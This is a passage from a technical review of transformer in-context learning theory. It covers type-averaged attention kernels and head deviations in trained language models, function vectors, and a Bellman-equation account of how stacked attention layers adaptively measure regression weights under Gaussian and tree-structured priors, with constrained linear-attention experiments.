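A different kind of mean-field theory treats the network as infinitely wide, so that the output of a feedforward block is an average over a distribution of neurons, which changes during training. In *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) used this limit to study a feedforward block followed by linear attention, an arrangement that can fit nonlinear rules. They assumed unlimited prompts and an attention layer that adapts much faster than the feedforward block. Under these assumptions, every point where the gradient of the loss is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle, and training almost always avoids the saddles. This helps explain how gradient descent can find useful features despite a complicated loss. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) takes a similar limit over attention heads, with an error of about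 $\sqrt{\log H/H}$ for $H$ heads. These results describe how a model acquires its weights, but do not identify the circuits in a particular language model.

### Average attention in trained language models

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measure averages in real models without taking any quantity to infinity. They run a model on a large body of text and record the average attention each head gives from one vocabulary entry to another. They call a vocabulary entry a token type, so "cold" is one type however often it occurs.

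For a given head, let $A_{st}$ be the total attention that a query of type $s$ gives to all tokens of type $t$ in a context, or zero if there are none. The type-to-type attention kernel is its average over all contexts with a query of type $s$,

$$P_{st}=\langle A_{st}\rangle_s ,\qquad\text{and the predicted output is}\qquad \hat z_s=\sum_tP_{st}\,v(c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the average vector of type $t$ at that layer, and $v$ applies the head's value and output matrices. Each row of $P$ sums to one, so the kernel is a valid attention pattern, but it is the same for every context.

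To test how much this average captures, Adler and colleagues started from the input embeddings and applied the kernels and the model's own feedforward blocks layer by layer. This gave a predicted average vector for each of the 1,000 most frequent types, which make up about two thirds of the text. No parameters were fitted to the true averages. The table shows the cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors, averaged over layers, after subtracting the mean over all types:

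| Model | Measured kernel | No context | Word co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The second column of figures comes from running each type through the network on its own, and the third from replacing the kernel with counts of which words occur near each other. A numerical instability in Qwen's first layer affects its co-occurrence result. The high figures without context show that much of a type's average vector depends on the type alone, so the gain over that baseline is the better measure of what the kernel adds. The full prediction was less accurate for two Llama models. Their kernels predicted the attention outputs as accurately as those in the other models, but applying a feedforward block to an average vector gave a poor approximation of the average of the block's outputs.

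### Deviation from the average

A prediction for a particular context needs one more step. Let $W_{st}$ be the average attention from type $s$ to type $t$ in contexts that contain $t$. If each type occurs only once in a context $X$, the predicted attention and output are

$$\hat A_t=\frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'\in X}W_{st'}},\qquad \hat z=\sum_{t\in X}\hat A_t\,\bar v_t ,$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the average value vector of type $t$ over the whole body of text. If a context contains three types with average attentions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the head should give them 50%, 25% and 25%. Shuffling the tokens before the query doesn't change this prediction. The head's deviation is

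$$D=1-\cos(z,\hat z),$$

where $z$ is its actual output. It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Adler and colleagues used this prediction to find out when context-specific attention becomes important during training. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights, they replaced the output of every head with $\hat z$ wherever the query was one of the 1,000 most frequent types. Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, although the loss had already fallen by more than three nats. The effect began to grow around step 128 and grew sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. The timing was the same for all three sizes, so it seems to depend on the amount of training data rather than the number of weights.

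A barely trained head resembles its average, as expected, because random weights spread attention almost evenly. A head's attention varied between types by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, compared with more than 20 at the end. More interestingly, the models learned a lot without any context-specific attention. The gap also opened well before induction heads usually form, so they cannot account for all of it.

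Later in training, the gap kept widening, although the average deviation of the heads levelled off or fell. Larger models had a lower loss than smaller ones, but all three had similar losses with the replacement. Adler and colleagues conclude that the advantage of larger models comes from context-dependent processing. The size of the late gap should be interpreted with some caution, because replacing every head at once gives later layers inputs they never normally receive.

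The deviation also differs between kinds of prompts in finished models. Adler and colleagues compared repeated random tokens, five examples of a task such as antonyms, ordinary web text, and random tokens without a repeat. The loss increase, in nats, results from replacing the heads' outputs with $\hat z$:

| Prompt | Deviation, GPT-2 | Loss increase | Deviation, Gemma-2 2B | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
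| Repeated tokens | 0.46 | 9.2 | 0.54 | 14.0 |
| Task examples | 0.37 | 9.9 | 0.50 | 18.0 |
| Web text | 0.29 | 2.4 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| Random tokens | 0.29 | −0.8 | 0.41 | 2.0 |

Both kinds of in-context learning produced larger deviations than the random-token control. But the random tokens also deviated considerably, because they are unlike the text used to compute the averages, so a large deviation alone is not evidence of in-context learning.

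An exact identity separates two sources of the difference between the actual and predicted outputs:

$$z-\hat z=\sum_t(A_t-\hat A_t)\,v_t+\sum_t\hat A_t\,(v_t-\bar v_t).$$

The first sum comes from unusual attention, and the second from values $v_t$ that the context shifts away from their usual average. For task examples in Gemma-2, unusual attention contributed 0.29 to the deviation and unusual values 0.21. For random tokens, the contributions were 0.33 and 0.08. In this model, the values set the task prompts apart, which fits Bakalova and colleagues' finding that information passes between the examples before the last token attends to them. In GPT-2, both parts were only slightly larger for task examples than for random tokens.

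To find the heads responsible, Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2, this time averaging each head's outputs over contexts before calculating the deviation. The top twenty included three induction heads and five other heads that earlier work had linked to copying names in sentences. Five of the top seven heads mainly transmit positions, so the ranking does not pick out in-context learning alone. Previous-token heads, the other half of the induction circuit, were near the bottom. Their attention is hard to predict in any single context, but averaged over many contexts it reduces to how often one token follows another, which the kernel already contains.

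In the smallest Pythia model, the ranking began to correlate with the heads' induction scores as induction developed. The correlation was not significant up to step 256, reached 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 in the window when induction heads form. Adler and colleagues offer the deviation as a diagnostic, not a theory of in-context learning. Copying a match, taking a gradient step and writing a function vector can all produce a large deviation, so we cannot tell from its size which algorithm a head carries out.

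### Deviations as function vectors

The direction of the deviation can still encode the task. For prompts that end in a colon, Adler and colleagues average each head's output at the final colon over the task prompts, then subtract the output $\hat z_s$ that the kernel predicts for a colon in general. They select the ten heads with the longest difference vectors and sum these vectors. This takes one forward pass per prompt. The standard method of Todd and colleagues also requires shuffled prompts and a separate patching test for every head.

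The two methods differ both in how they choose heads and in which vectors they add up, so Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations. They inserted the result into Gemma-2 2B without examples and measured accuracy on 120 queries per task:

| Task | Heads from patching, average outputs | Heads from patching, deviations | Heads from deviation, average outputs | Heads from deviation, deviations |
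|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country's capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country's language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country's currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The standard method (first column of figures) and the pure deviation method (last column) both average just under 40%, but they succeed on different tasks. Choosing heads by patching and then adding their deviations averages 58%. Subtracting the average output probably helps because it removes what these heads output at any colon, whatever the task, but it did not help on any task when the heads were chosen by deviation. The failure of those heads on capitals and currencies shows that a head's output can differ greatly from its average without carrying the information that later layers need.

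The two selections shared only two or three of their ten heads in Gemma-2 and four to seven in GPT-J, where the methods performed about equally well. In GPT-2, the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city for all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The vector specified the kind of answer, but the small model did not combine it with the country in the query.

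## How successive layers can narrow down the task

A transformer with several layers averages over its examples several times, and each new average can depend on the earlier ones. Raj and Reddy's *Adaptive inference and function vectors in deep transformers* (June 2026; revised in November as *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*) bases a theory of in-context learning on this possibility. In the theory, early layers roughly identify the task in the prompt, and later layers use this estimate to extract finer details. Whether this works better than extracting everything at once depends on the prior over context variables.

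### One round of averaging

Suppose first that there is only one layer. An embedding function $\lambda_1$ turns each example $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ into $d$ numbers, and attention averages them over the context:

$$\varphi_1=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_1(z_i).$$

For the one-dimensional examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the embedding $\lambda_1(x,y)=yx$ gives 2 and 8, so their average is $\varphi_1=5$. The query can use this average, but no information passes from the query to the examples.

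The query gets all its information about the context through these $d$ numbers, so Raj and Reddy call $\varphi_1$ the function vector. As with function vectors in language models, patching $\varphi_1$ into a run on another context transfers the task to that run. The task recognition head in the Markov chain networks is a one-layer system of this kind, with pairs of neighbouring states instead of examples.

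The first version of the paper calls the transformer a "mean-field interacting system". Like an atom in the mean-field model of a magnet, each example responds only to the average of the examples, in which each has a weight of $1/N$. In physics, this average is usually an approximation that replaces the real forces between pairs of atoms, but in this theory it is exact because the examples influence one another only through it. Linear attention, which uses a pooled statistic, has the same property.

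### The accumulated vector as a record

With more layers, the embedding in each layer may depend on the averages from all the layers before it. The model appends each new average to the function vector:

$$\Phi_{\ell+1}=\Phi_\ell\oplus\varphi_{\ell+1},\qquad \varphi_{\ell+1}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_{\ell+1}(z_i,\Phi_\ell).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one list of numbers follows the other, so $\Phi_\ell$ has $d\ell$ entries. It starts out empty.

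To choose the next embedding well, the network seems to need a record of which embeddings it has already used, because a number means little without knowing what it measures. Storing the embeddings themselves would be awkward because they are functions, but $\Phi_\ell$ already contains this information. Suppose that $d=1$ and that the trained second layer computes average A if $\varphi_1$ is positive and average B if it is negative. If $\Phi_2=(0.7,-0.4)$, then $-0.4$ must be a value of average A, because the first entry is positive. The same reasoning works for every later layer, so the sequence of results is enough to reconstruct the sequence of choices. $\Phi_\ell$ is a state variable in the sense that, together with the fixed weights, it determines what the network has measured, the results, and what it will measure next.

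*Statistical Mechanics of Function Vectors*, a conference talk abstract by Raj and Reddy, describes a function vector as an internal state that specifies a prior over functions. In the layered theory, this prior changes from layer to layer, with the posterior distribution of $\theta$ given $\Phi_\ell$ serving as the prior for layer $\ell+1$.

### The best choice in each layer

An embedding that looks best for the next layer alone may be a poor preparation for the layers after it. The best strategy therefore has to be worked out backwards. Let $V_L(\Phi_L)$ be the expected loss at the query if the network makes the best possible prediction from the final vector $\Phi_L$. For the earlier layers,

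$$V_\ell(\Phi_\ell)=\min_{\lambda}\;\big\langle V_{\ell+1}(\Phi_\ell\oplus\varphi)\big\rangle_{\varphi\sim P_\lambda(\cdot\mid\Phi_\ell)} .$$

This is a Bellman equation, the standard equation for making a series of decisions. The average $\varphi$ that a candidate embedding $\lambda$ will produce from state $\Phi_\ell$ isn't known in advance, but the results so far make some values more likely than others. The best embedding is the one with the lowest expected final loss, averaged over these values according to their likelihood. Once the best embedding is known for every possible state before the last layer, the same calculation gives the best choice one layer earlier, and so on back to the first.

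Statisticians use the same equation to plan a series of experiments, each of which may depend on the results of the previous ones. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that solving it exactly is usually infeasible, because this requires going through all possible histories, and that a common remedy is to replace the history with a few summary numbers. A transformer doesn't solve the equation while it processes a prompt either. Raj and Reddy hypothesize that training on many prompts produces weights that approximate a solution, and that the forward pass only applies them.

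Each part of the transformer then has its own role:

- Attention pools. It averages the embedded examples and adds the result to the function vector.
- The feedforward blocks between the attention steps route. They take an example and the current function vector and determine which information from the example goes into the next average, $(z,\Phi_\ell)\to\lambda_{\ell+1}$.
- The feedforward block at the end decodes. It combines the query with the final function vector and outputs a prediction, $(x,\Phi_L)\to\hat y$.

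For this to work, the residual stream has to keep the original example intact through all the layers, since a later layer may need a part of it that earlier layers did not use. The function vector needs a separate subspace with at least $dL$ dimensions.

This theory adds a routing role to the earlier accounts of feedforward blocks. The features a router computes depend on what the network has already inferred, so they vary between prompts. A block that computes $x^2$ before attention also changes what attention pools, but it computes the same feature in every prompt.

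### Measuring regression weights on a fixed budget

A deeper network usually passes more information between its tokens, so a fair test of depth has to hold the amount of information constant. Raj and Reddy fix the communication budget $M=dL$, the total number of scalars that the context tokens can share over all layers. One layer that shares eight numbers has the same budget as eight layers that share one number each.

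They apply the theory to linear regression with $K$ inputs that vary equally in all directions, $y=\theta\cdot x+\eta$, and to embeddings of the form $\lambda_\ell=y\,W_\ell x$. The matrix $W_\ell$ has $d$ rows, each of which selects one direction. The average over the examples contains

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ix_i=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_ix_i^{\top}\Big)\theta+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_ix_i .$$

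In a long context the bracket approaches the identity matrix. The last term is a random vector whose variance in every direction is $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. It would normally vanish in long contexts, so the theory lets $\sigma^2$ grow with $N$ and keeps $\tau^2=\sigma^2/N$ fixed. Each layer then obtains

$$\varphi_\ell=W_\ell(\theta+\xi),$$

where every entry of $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$. A layer thus measures $\theta$ along $d$ directions of its choice, with some error. For random queries, the expected squared error of the best prediction equals the total variance of $\theta$ that remains, summed over all $K$ directions, once the function vector is known.

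The noise is added before the measurement, so multiplying a row of $W_\ell$ by ten scales the signal and noise equally and doesn't improve their ratio. *Info-Greedy Sequential Adaptive Compressed Sensing* (Braun, Pokutta and Xie, 2014) studies the same arrangement in signal processing, where the aim is to reconstruct a signal from few measurements, but with fresh noise in each measurement, so repeating one helps. In the transformer, all layers read the same examples with the same noise $\xi$, so measuring the same direction again gives the same number.

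When Bordelon and colleagues analysed layers as repeated gradient steps, one step was enough for inputs of this kind in an unlimited context. If additional layers help in this setting, it must be for a reason other than taking more gradient steps.

### Why depth adds nothing with a Gaussian prior

Suppose that $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $C_0$. Let $A_\ell$ be the matrix that contains the rows of $W_1,\dots,W_\ell$, all the directions measured so far. The covariance of $\theta$ that remains after these measurements is

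$$C_{\theta\mid\Phi_\ell}=C_0-C_0A_\ell^{\top}\big[A_\ell(C_0+\tau^2I)A_\ell^{\top}\big]^{\dagger}A_\ell C_0 ,$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the inverse, or its generalisation if some rows are redundant. The formula contains the directions but not the results.

In a single direction with prior variance $v$, the remaining variance is $v\tau^2/(v+\tau^2)$. For $v=4$ and $\tau^2=1$, this is 0.8. A measured value of 1 gives an estimate of 0.8 and a measured value of 10 gives an estimate of 8, but the remaining variance is the same in both cases. The measured values move the centre of the posterior without changing its shape, so they don't help in choosing which direction to measure in the next layer.

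If three directions have variances 4, 2 and 1 and the network can measure only two numbers, it does best to measure the first two directions. This leaves $0.8+0.67+1=2.47$ of the original variance of 7. The loss is the same whether one layer makes both measurements or two layers make one each. In general, the best strategy is to measure the $M$ directions with the largest prior variance, however the network distributes the measurements over its layers.

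Feedforward blocks don't help either. The best estimate is each measured value multiplied by $v/(v+\tau^2)$, here 0.8 and 0.67, and a single layer of linear attention can compute this by itself.

Liu, Chong and Scharf (2012) had found the same thing in signal processing. In *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models*, they showed that for Gaussian signals, a strategy that always takes the most informative next measurement never uses the values of earlier measurements. Braun and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the covariance is known, but it fails when the signal comes from a mixture of several Gaussians. In their simulations with three components, choosing the measurements one after another gave smaller errors than fixing them all in advance. Early results help identify which component the signal came from, and each component has its own directions of large variance.

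### A tree with two levels

Raj and Reddy construct a prior in which the early results matter as much as possible. It is structured as a binary tree, where each branching node is a coordinate of $\theta$ and each leaf is a possible value of $\theta$. A path from the root to a leaf takes the plus or minus branch at each node. The coordinates on the path are nonzero, with signs that match the branches taken, and all other coordinates are zero. The magnitude of the nonzero coordinates is multiplied by $\sqrt\alpha$ at each successive level, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

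A tree with two levels has three nodes: the root, its plus child and its minus child. With $\alpha=0.5$, the four equally likely regression vectors are:

| Branches taken | Root | Plus child | Minus child |
|---|---|---|---|
| plus, plus | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |
| plus, minus | 0.82 | −0.58 | 0 |
| minus, plus | −0.82 | 0 | 0.58 |
| minus, minus | −0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |

The larger value is $\kappa=0.82$, a constant that gives every vector length one, and the smaller value is $\kappa\sqrt\alpha=0.58$.

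The three coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under a Gaussian prior with these variances, the coordinates would be independent, and two measurements would always leave at least 1/6 of the total variance. In the tree, however, the sign of the root determines which child is zero, a dependence that covariances do not capture.

Suppose the budget is two numbers and the network measures the root first. A two-layer network can make the second measurement depend on the first result. The feedforward block sets the next embedding to the label times the plus child's input if that result is positive, and to the label times the minus child's input otherwise. Without noise, this identifies $\theta$ exactly. Measuring the wrong child would leave a variance of 1/3, so measuring the correct child is the optimal choice under the Bellman equation.

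A network with one layer has to fix both directions in advance. If it measures the root and the plus child, it learns nothing about the second branch in half of all prompts. It can do better by measuring both children at once, along the direction $(e_++e_-)/\sqrt2$, where $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the two children's coordinates. One of them is always zero, so the result still gives the sign of the other. But the division by $\sqrt2$, which keeps the direction at length one, also weakens the signal:

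$$\text{adaptive: }\pm\kappa\sqrt{\alpha}=\pm0.58,\qquad \text{fixed: }\pm\kappa\sqrt{\alpha/2}=\pm0.41 .$$

The noise has standard deviation $\tau$ in both cases. With $\tau=0.4$, the sign of the second measurement is wrong in 15% of prompts if the direction is fixed, and in 7% if the direction is adaptive and the first measurement was right. The first measurement is wrong in only 2% of prompts. The second adaptive measurement then contains only noise and its sign is wrong half the time, which raises the overall error rate of the adaptive method to 8%.

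### Deeper trees and the noise limit

A tree with $h$ levels has $K=2^h-1$ nodes and $2^h$ leaves. With $s_1,\dots,s_h=\pm1$ for the branches, a leaf corresponds to

$$\theta=\kappa\left(s_1\,e_{\text{root}}+\sqrt\alpha\;s_2\,e_{s_1}+\alpha\,s_3\,e_{s_1s_2}+\dots+\alpha^{(h-1)/2}\,s_h\,e_{s_1\dots s_{h-1}}\right),\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^h}},$$

where $e_{s_1\dots s_m}$ is the coordinate of the node that the path reaches after $m$ branches. If the first $m$ branches are known, the remaining variance is roughly $\alpha^m$.

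The best strategy for a Gaussian prior measures the coordinates with the largest variance, which are nearest the root. Each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, so $M$ measurements reach only about $\log_2M$ levels down. With $h=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$, seven measurements cover three levels and leave 12% of the variance even without noise. This is also the best that one layer of linear attention can do without feedforward blocks, because its optimal weights depend only on the prior covariance.

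A fixed strategy with a nonlinear decoder can make one symmetric measurement per level, summing all the nodes at depth $m$ with equal weights of $2^{-m/2}$. Only one of those nodes is on the path, so each measurement reveals one branch, and $M$ measurements reveal the path down to level $M$. The signal at depth $m$ is $\kappa(\alpha/2)^{m/2}$.

An adaptive strategy with one number per layer measures the root, moves to the child that the sign indicates, measures that child, and so on. Its signal at depth $m$ is $\kappa\alpha^{m/2}$ if it is still on the right path. The table compares the two for $h=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, with the probability of misreading the sign:

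| Depth of the node | Adaptive signal | Misread | Symmetric signal | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 0.71 | under 0.1% | 0.71 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | under 0.1% | 0.35 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.35 | under 0.1% | 0.18 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.09 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 4% | 0.04 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 11% | 0.02 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.09 | 19% | 0.01 | 46% |

Both strategies become unreliable where the signal falls below the noise. Setting the two equal gives the cutoffs

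$$m^*_{\text{ada}}\approx\frac{2\log(\tau/\kappa)}{\log\alpha}\approx5.6,\qquad m^*_{\text{sym}}\approx\frac{2\log(\tau/\kappa)}{\log(\alpha/2)}\approx2.8 .$$

The theory therefore predicts that depth makes little difference up to a budget of about three numbers, and that the adaptive strategy does better beyond that. The remaining variance is about $\alpha^m$, so going down 5.6 levels instead of 2.8 reduces it from 14% to 2%. This is a rough estimate, because the misreading rates in the table rise gradually, with no sharp limit.

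The ratio of the two cutoffs is $1+\ln2/\ln(1/\alpha)$ at any noise level. It is 2 for $\alpha=0.5$ and about 4 for $\alpha=0.8$, if the tree is deep enough. Adaptive measurement therefore helps most when the fine details of the task carry nearly as much weight as the coarse ones.

Giving the nodes unequal weights would not remove the fixed strategy's disadvantage. The coordinates at depth $m$ are uncorrelated and all have variance $\kappa^2(\alpha/2)^m$, so every combination of them with length one has this variance too. A fixed strategy can therefore strengthen the signal for some branches only by weakening it for others. It can, however, take more measurements. Measuring each of the eight nodes at depth 3 separately gives the full signal of 0.25 wherever the path goes. Matching the adaptive signal down to depth 5 this way takes a single layer 63 numbers instead of six. In this theory,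 depth reduces the amount of communication needed, but a wide enough layer could do anything that depth makes possible.

The advantage also depends on noise. Braun and colleagues point out that without noise, a single measurement with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on can recover a whole signal of zeros and ones. Likewise, one fixed number could encode all the branches of the tree, and neither a larger budget nor more layers would improve on it. Noise erases the small differences between the encoded values.

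Decoding requires more than reading signs, because the adaptive strategy never goes back to correct a wrong turn. The best decoder compares the whole function vector with what each leaf would have produced. If $W$ contains all the directions measured, the probability of a leaf $\sigma$ with regression vector $\theta(\sigma)$ is

$$\rho(\sigma\mid\Phi)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\Phi-W\theta(\sigma)\|^2}{2\tau^2}\Big),$$

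and the best prediction averages $\theta(\sigma)\cdot x$ with these probabilities. After a wrong turn, all later measurements are of coordinates that are zero. A series of values near zero where the decoder would expect 0.35 or 0.25 is therefore evidence of an earlier mistake, and the decoder can give less weight to the leaves on that path.

### Earlier results on tree-shaped signals

Following a tree from the top has a precedent in signal processing. In *Efficient Adaptive Compressive Sensing Using Sparse Hierarchical Learned Dictionaries*, Soni and Haupt (2011) considered signals whose nonzero entries form a connected part of a tree that includes the root. This is often roughly true of images broken down into coarse and fine features. Their procedure measures the root first, then measures a node's children only if the node's value exceeds a threshold.

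*On the Fundamental Limits of Recovering Tree Sparse Vectors* (Soni and Haupt, 2013) derives how strong the nonzero entries of a vector must be for any method to locate them all. With $k$ nonzero entries among $n$ and $m$ noisy measurements, random fixed measurements fail below a strength of order $\sqrt{(n/m)\log k}$ times the noise. An adaptive procedure that uses the tree structure succeeds from about $\sqrt{(k/m)\log k}$ times the noise. For 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000, the adaptive threshold is ten times lower, ignoring constants. Using either the tree structure or adaptive measurement alone lowers the required strength by at most a logarithmic factor.

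These theorems support the general claim that hierarchical structure and adaptive measurement are far more useful together than separately. They do not give the size of the advantage in the regression task, where the fixed strategy uses directions designed for the tree instead of random ones, and the paths are simpler, with exactly one nonzero node on each level.

### What the theory assumes

The theory requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as in the regression task. In ordinary text the order matters, and an average over single tokens loses it unless earlier layers have already combined neighbouring tokens. The theory also lets every example use an average over the whole context, but in a language model that reads from left to right, the representation of an early example can't include evidence from later ones.

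The theory leaves out softmax attention, which can pick out a particular example. A linear attention head computes one average for all queries, so the numbers it passes on are easy to count. A softmax head can extract a different average for each query from the same context, so $M$ no longer limits what it can pass on. Even with linear attention, it is unclear how much the budget would constrain a language model, where a single head of ordinary width can share thousands of numbers. A limit of eight matters for a task with 255 coordinates, but nobody knows the corresponding figures for tasks in natural text.

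The regression results assume long contexts with very noisy labels. For $\tau=0.1$ and 1,000 examples, the label noise has a variance of 10, compared with 1 for $\theta\cdot x$. At that length, chance differences between the sampled inputs and their true distribution add about a tenth to the noise variance, and they add more in shorter contexts. The embeddings are also restricted to the form $yWx$, whereas the general theory allows any function of the example.

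Finally, the comparison between adaptive and fixed strategies relies on two shortcuts. The best adaptive strategy is hard to compute, so Raj and Reddy use the simple rule of following the signs. The true optimum might beat this rule, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of depth. The best fixed strategy is also hard to find among all directions in 255 dimensions. They therefore search numerically among combinations of the eight symmetric directions and the 15 coordinates in the top four levels, which span only 19 dimensions. This restricted search can miss better fixed strategies and thus overstate the benefit of depth.

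## Tests of the layer-by-layer theory in constrained linear attention models

To test their theory, Raj and Reddy trained transformers that can do little besides what the theory describes, which rules out many rival explanations before training starts. An ordinary transformer could reach a low error by correcting labels from layer to layer, by computing nonlinear features of the examples, or by adapting its measurements, and it is hard to tell from the trained network which of these it does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this problem even in tiny networks, as they report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, and then searched it exhaustively for explanations. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly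 on their own, and two incompatible algorithms both passed the usual causal tests without error.

### The constrained architecture

In the constrained model, the residual stream at each position has two parts. One part holds the original token $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ and never changes. The other part, $p_\ell$, is a workspace for what the network has inferred about the context, and it is the same at every position. With $d$ attention heads, layer $\ell$ computes

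$$W^K_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(p_\ell),\qquad \varphi_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(W^V_\ell z_j)\odot(W^K_\ell z_j),$$

$$p_{\ell+1}=p_\ell+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,W^O_\ell\big(\varphi_\ell\odot W^Q_\ell\,p_\ell\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The equations leave out some normalisation steps.) The feedforward block reads the workspace and outputs the key matrix. Attention multiplies the value of each token by its key, averages the products over the context and writes the resulting $d$ numbers to the workspace, where the next layer can read them. After the last layer, a decoder made of three feedforward blocks combines the workspace with the query and outputs the prediction.

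Suppose that $d=1$, the value is the label $y$, and the key is a combination $k\cdot x$ of the inputs. In a long context, the average of the key times the value is $k\cdot(\theta+\xi)$, the noisy measurement of $\theta$ that the theory assumes. Positive and negative results at the root of the tree shift the workspace in opposite directions, so the feedforward block in layer 2 can set the keys to the matching child.

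Each restriction excludes a different way of solving the task:

- Every head passes on one scalar. An ordinary linear attention head with eight-dimensional keys and values pools a matrix of 64 numbers, whereas eight of these heads pool only eight numbers. A layer therefore can't get around the communication budget by sharing a large matrix.
- Attention reads only the original tokens, and no layer overwrites them. The network cannot replace a label with its remaining error, as stacked gradient steps do, and the examples cannot store information about one another.
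- The feedforward blocks between attention steps read only the workspace and set only the keys. They cannot compute features such as $x^2$ from the examples.

In this design, depth can hardly help except by letting later keys depend on earlier measurements.

### Three models with the same budget

Raj and Reddy compared three models that share the same total of $M$ numbers:

| Model | Attention layers | Numbers per layer | Feedforward blocks | Expected behaviour |
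|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $M$ | 1 | Yes | Adaptive measurements |
| B | 1 | $M$ | Yes | Best fixed measurements, nonlinear decoder |
| C | 1 | $M$ | No | Fixed measurements, linear prediction |

The workspace starts as the same constant vector in every prompt, so the feedforward block that sets model B's keys always has the same input, and the keys cannot depend on the context. Only B's decoder benefits from being nonlinear. With a budget of one, A and B are the same network.

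For a Gaussian prior, the theory predicts the same loss for all three models, because earlier results don't help in choosing later measurements. For the tree prior, it predicts that A and B separate once the budget exceeds about three. The table gives approximate losses for a tree with eight levels, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, where always predicting zero would give a loss of 1:

| Strategy | $M=1$ | $M=3$ | $M=8$ |
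|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, following the signs | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Fixed, one symmetric measurement per level | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Fixed, linear prediction (model C) | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Model B should do at least as well as the middle row, because it can also use other fixed measurements.

### Losses for the two priors

For the Gaussian prior, the variance of $\theta$ fell by a quarter from each principal direction to the next, and the noise was $\tau=0.01$. Each prompt had 4,096 examples, and training took 20,000 steps. For the tree prior, each prompt had 512 examples and training took 40,000 steps. Raj and Reddy trained every configuration with eight random seeds.

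The Gaussian task needs the longer context because its noise is very low. If $\theta$ has a total variance of 1, chance differences between the sampled inputs and their true distribution add noise with a variance of about $1/N$ in each direction. This is 0.00024 with 4,096 examples, more than twice $\tau^2=0.0001$, and would be about twenty times $\tau^2$ with 512. Even with 4,096 examples, the finite context had a visible effect at larger budgets.

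All three models had about the same loss on the Gaussian prior, close to the predicted curve. This is a useful control because A has far more weights than C but did no better. The result also agrees with Bordelon and colleagues' finding that depth helps with inputs of this kind only if the context is limited.

On the tree prior, C matched the predicted curve for linear prediction, and B matched the best fixed strategy that Raj and Reddy found numerically. A had a clearly lower loss than B.

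B could use all 255 dimensions, yet it reached about the same loss as the restricted numerical search for fixed strategies. This agreement makes it less likely that the benefit of depth is an artefact of the restricted search, although both searches could have stopped at the same suboptimal level.

A's advantage over B is also unlikely to come from its larger number of weights. Enlarging the block before B's attention step would not help, because the block's input is constant. A stronger decoder would hardly help either, since B already matches the loss of exact Bayesian decoding for the best fixed measurements found.

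However, A did not reach the loss of the adaptive strategy. That strategy is only a simple rule, so the best possible loss may be lower still. Doubling the context to 1,024 examples did not close the gap, and neither did adding layers to the blocks that set the keys, so the finite context and overly simple routers are unlikely causes.

Training may be the obstacle, because the block in layer 6 can learn a useful rule only once the earlier layers usually follow the right path and the decoder can decode what layer 6 measures. Decoding is also harder in A than in B, because the meaning of each number depends on the signs of the earlier ones.

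### Patching the keys

A low loss is only indirect evidence that the network's measurements are adaptive. To test this directly, Raj and Reddy ran model A with eight layers on a prompt from one leaf of the tree, the donor, and recorded the key matrix in every layer. They then ran it on a prompt from another leaf, the target, and replaced the key matrices from a chosen layer onward with the donor's. The target's examples stayed in place, so the network measured the target's $\theta$ along directions computed for the donor.

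A non-adaptive network would have the same key matrices for every prompt, so replacing them would change nothing. If the network instead follows the signs, the effect should depend on the layer where patching starts. Suppose the two leaves share their first three branches and then separate. Layers 1 to 4 measure the same nodes for both leaves, because the fourth node on the path depends only on the first three branches. From layer 5 onward, the donor's keys select nodes where the target's coordinates are zero, so the network measures only noise. Patching from layer 2 should therefore do the same damage as patching from layer 5, and patching from layer 7 should do less.

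If the leaves separate at the root, the damage should begin in layer 2, and the network can learn only the first branch, so about half of the variance remains. If the leaves differ only in the last branch, all eight measured nodes are the same and the patch should cause no damage.

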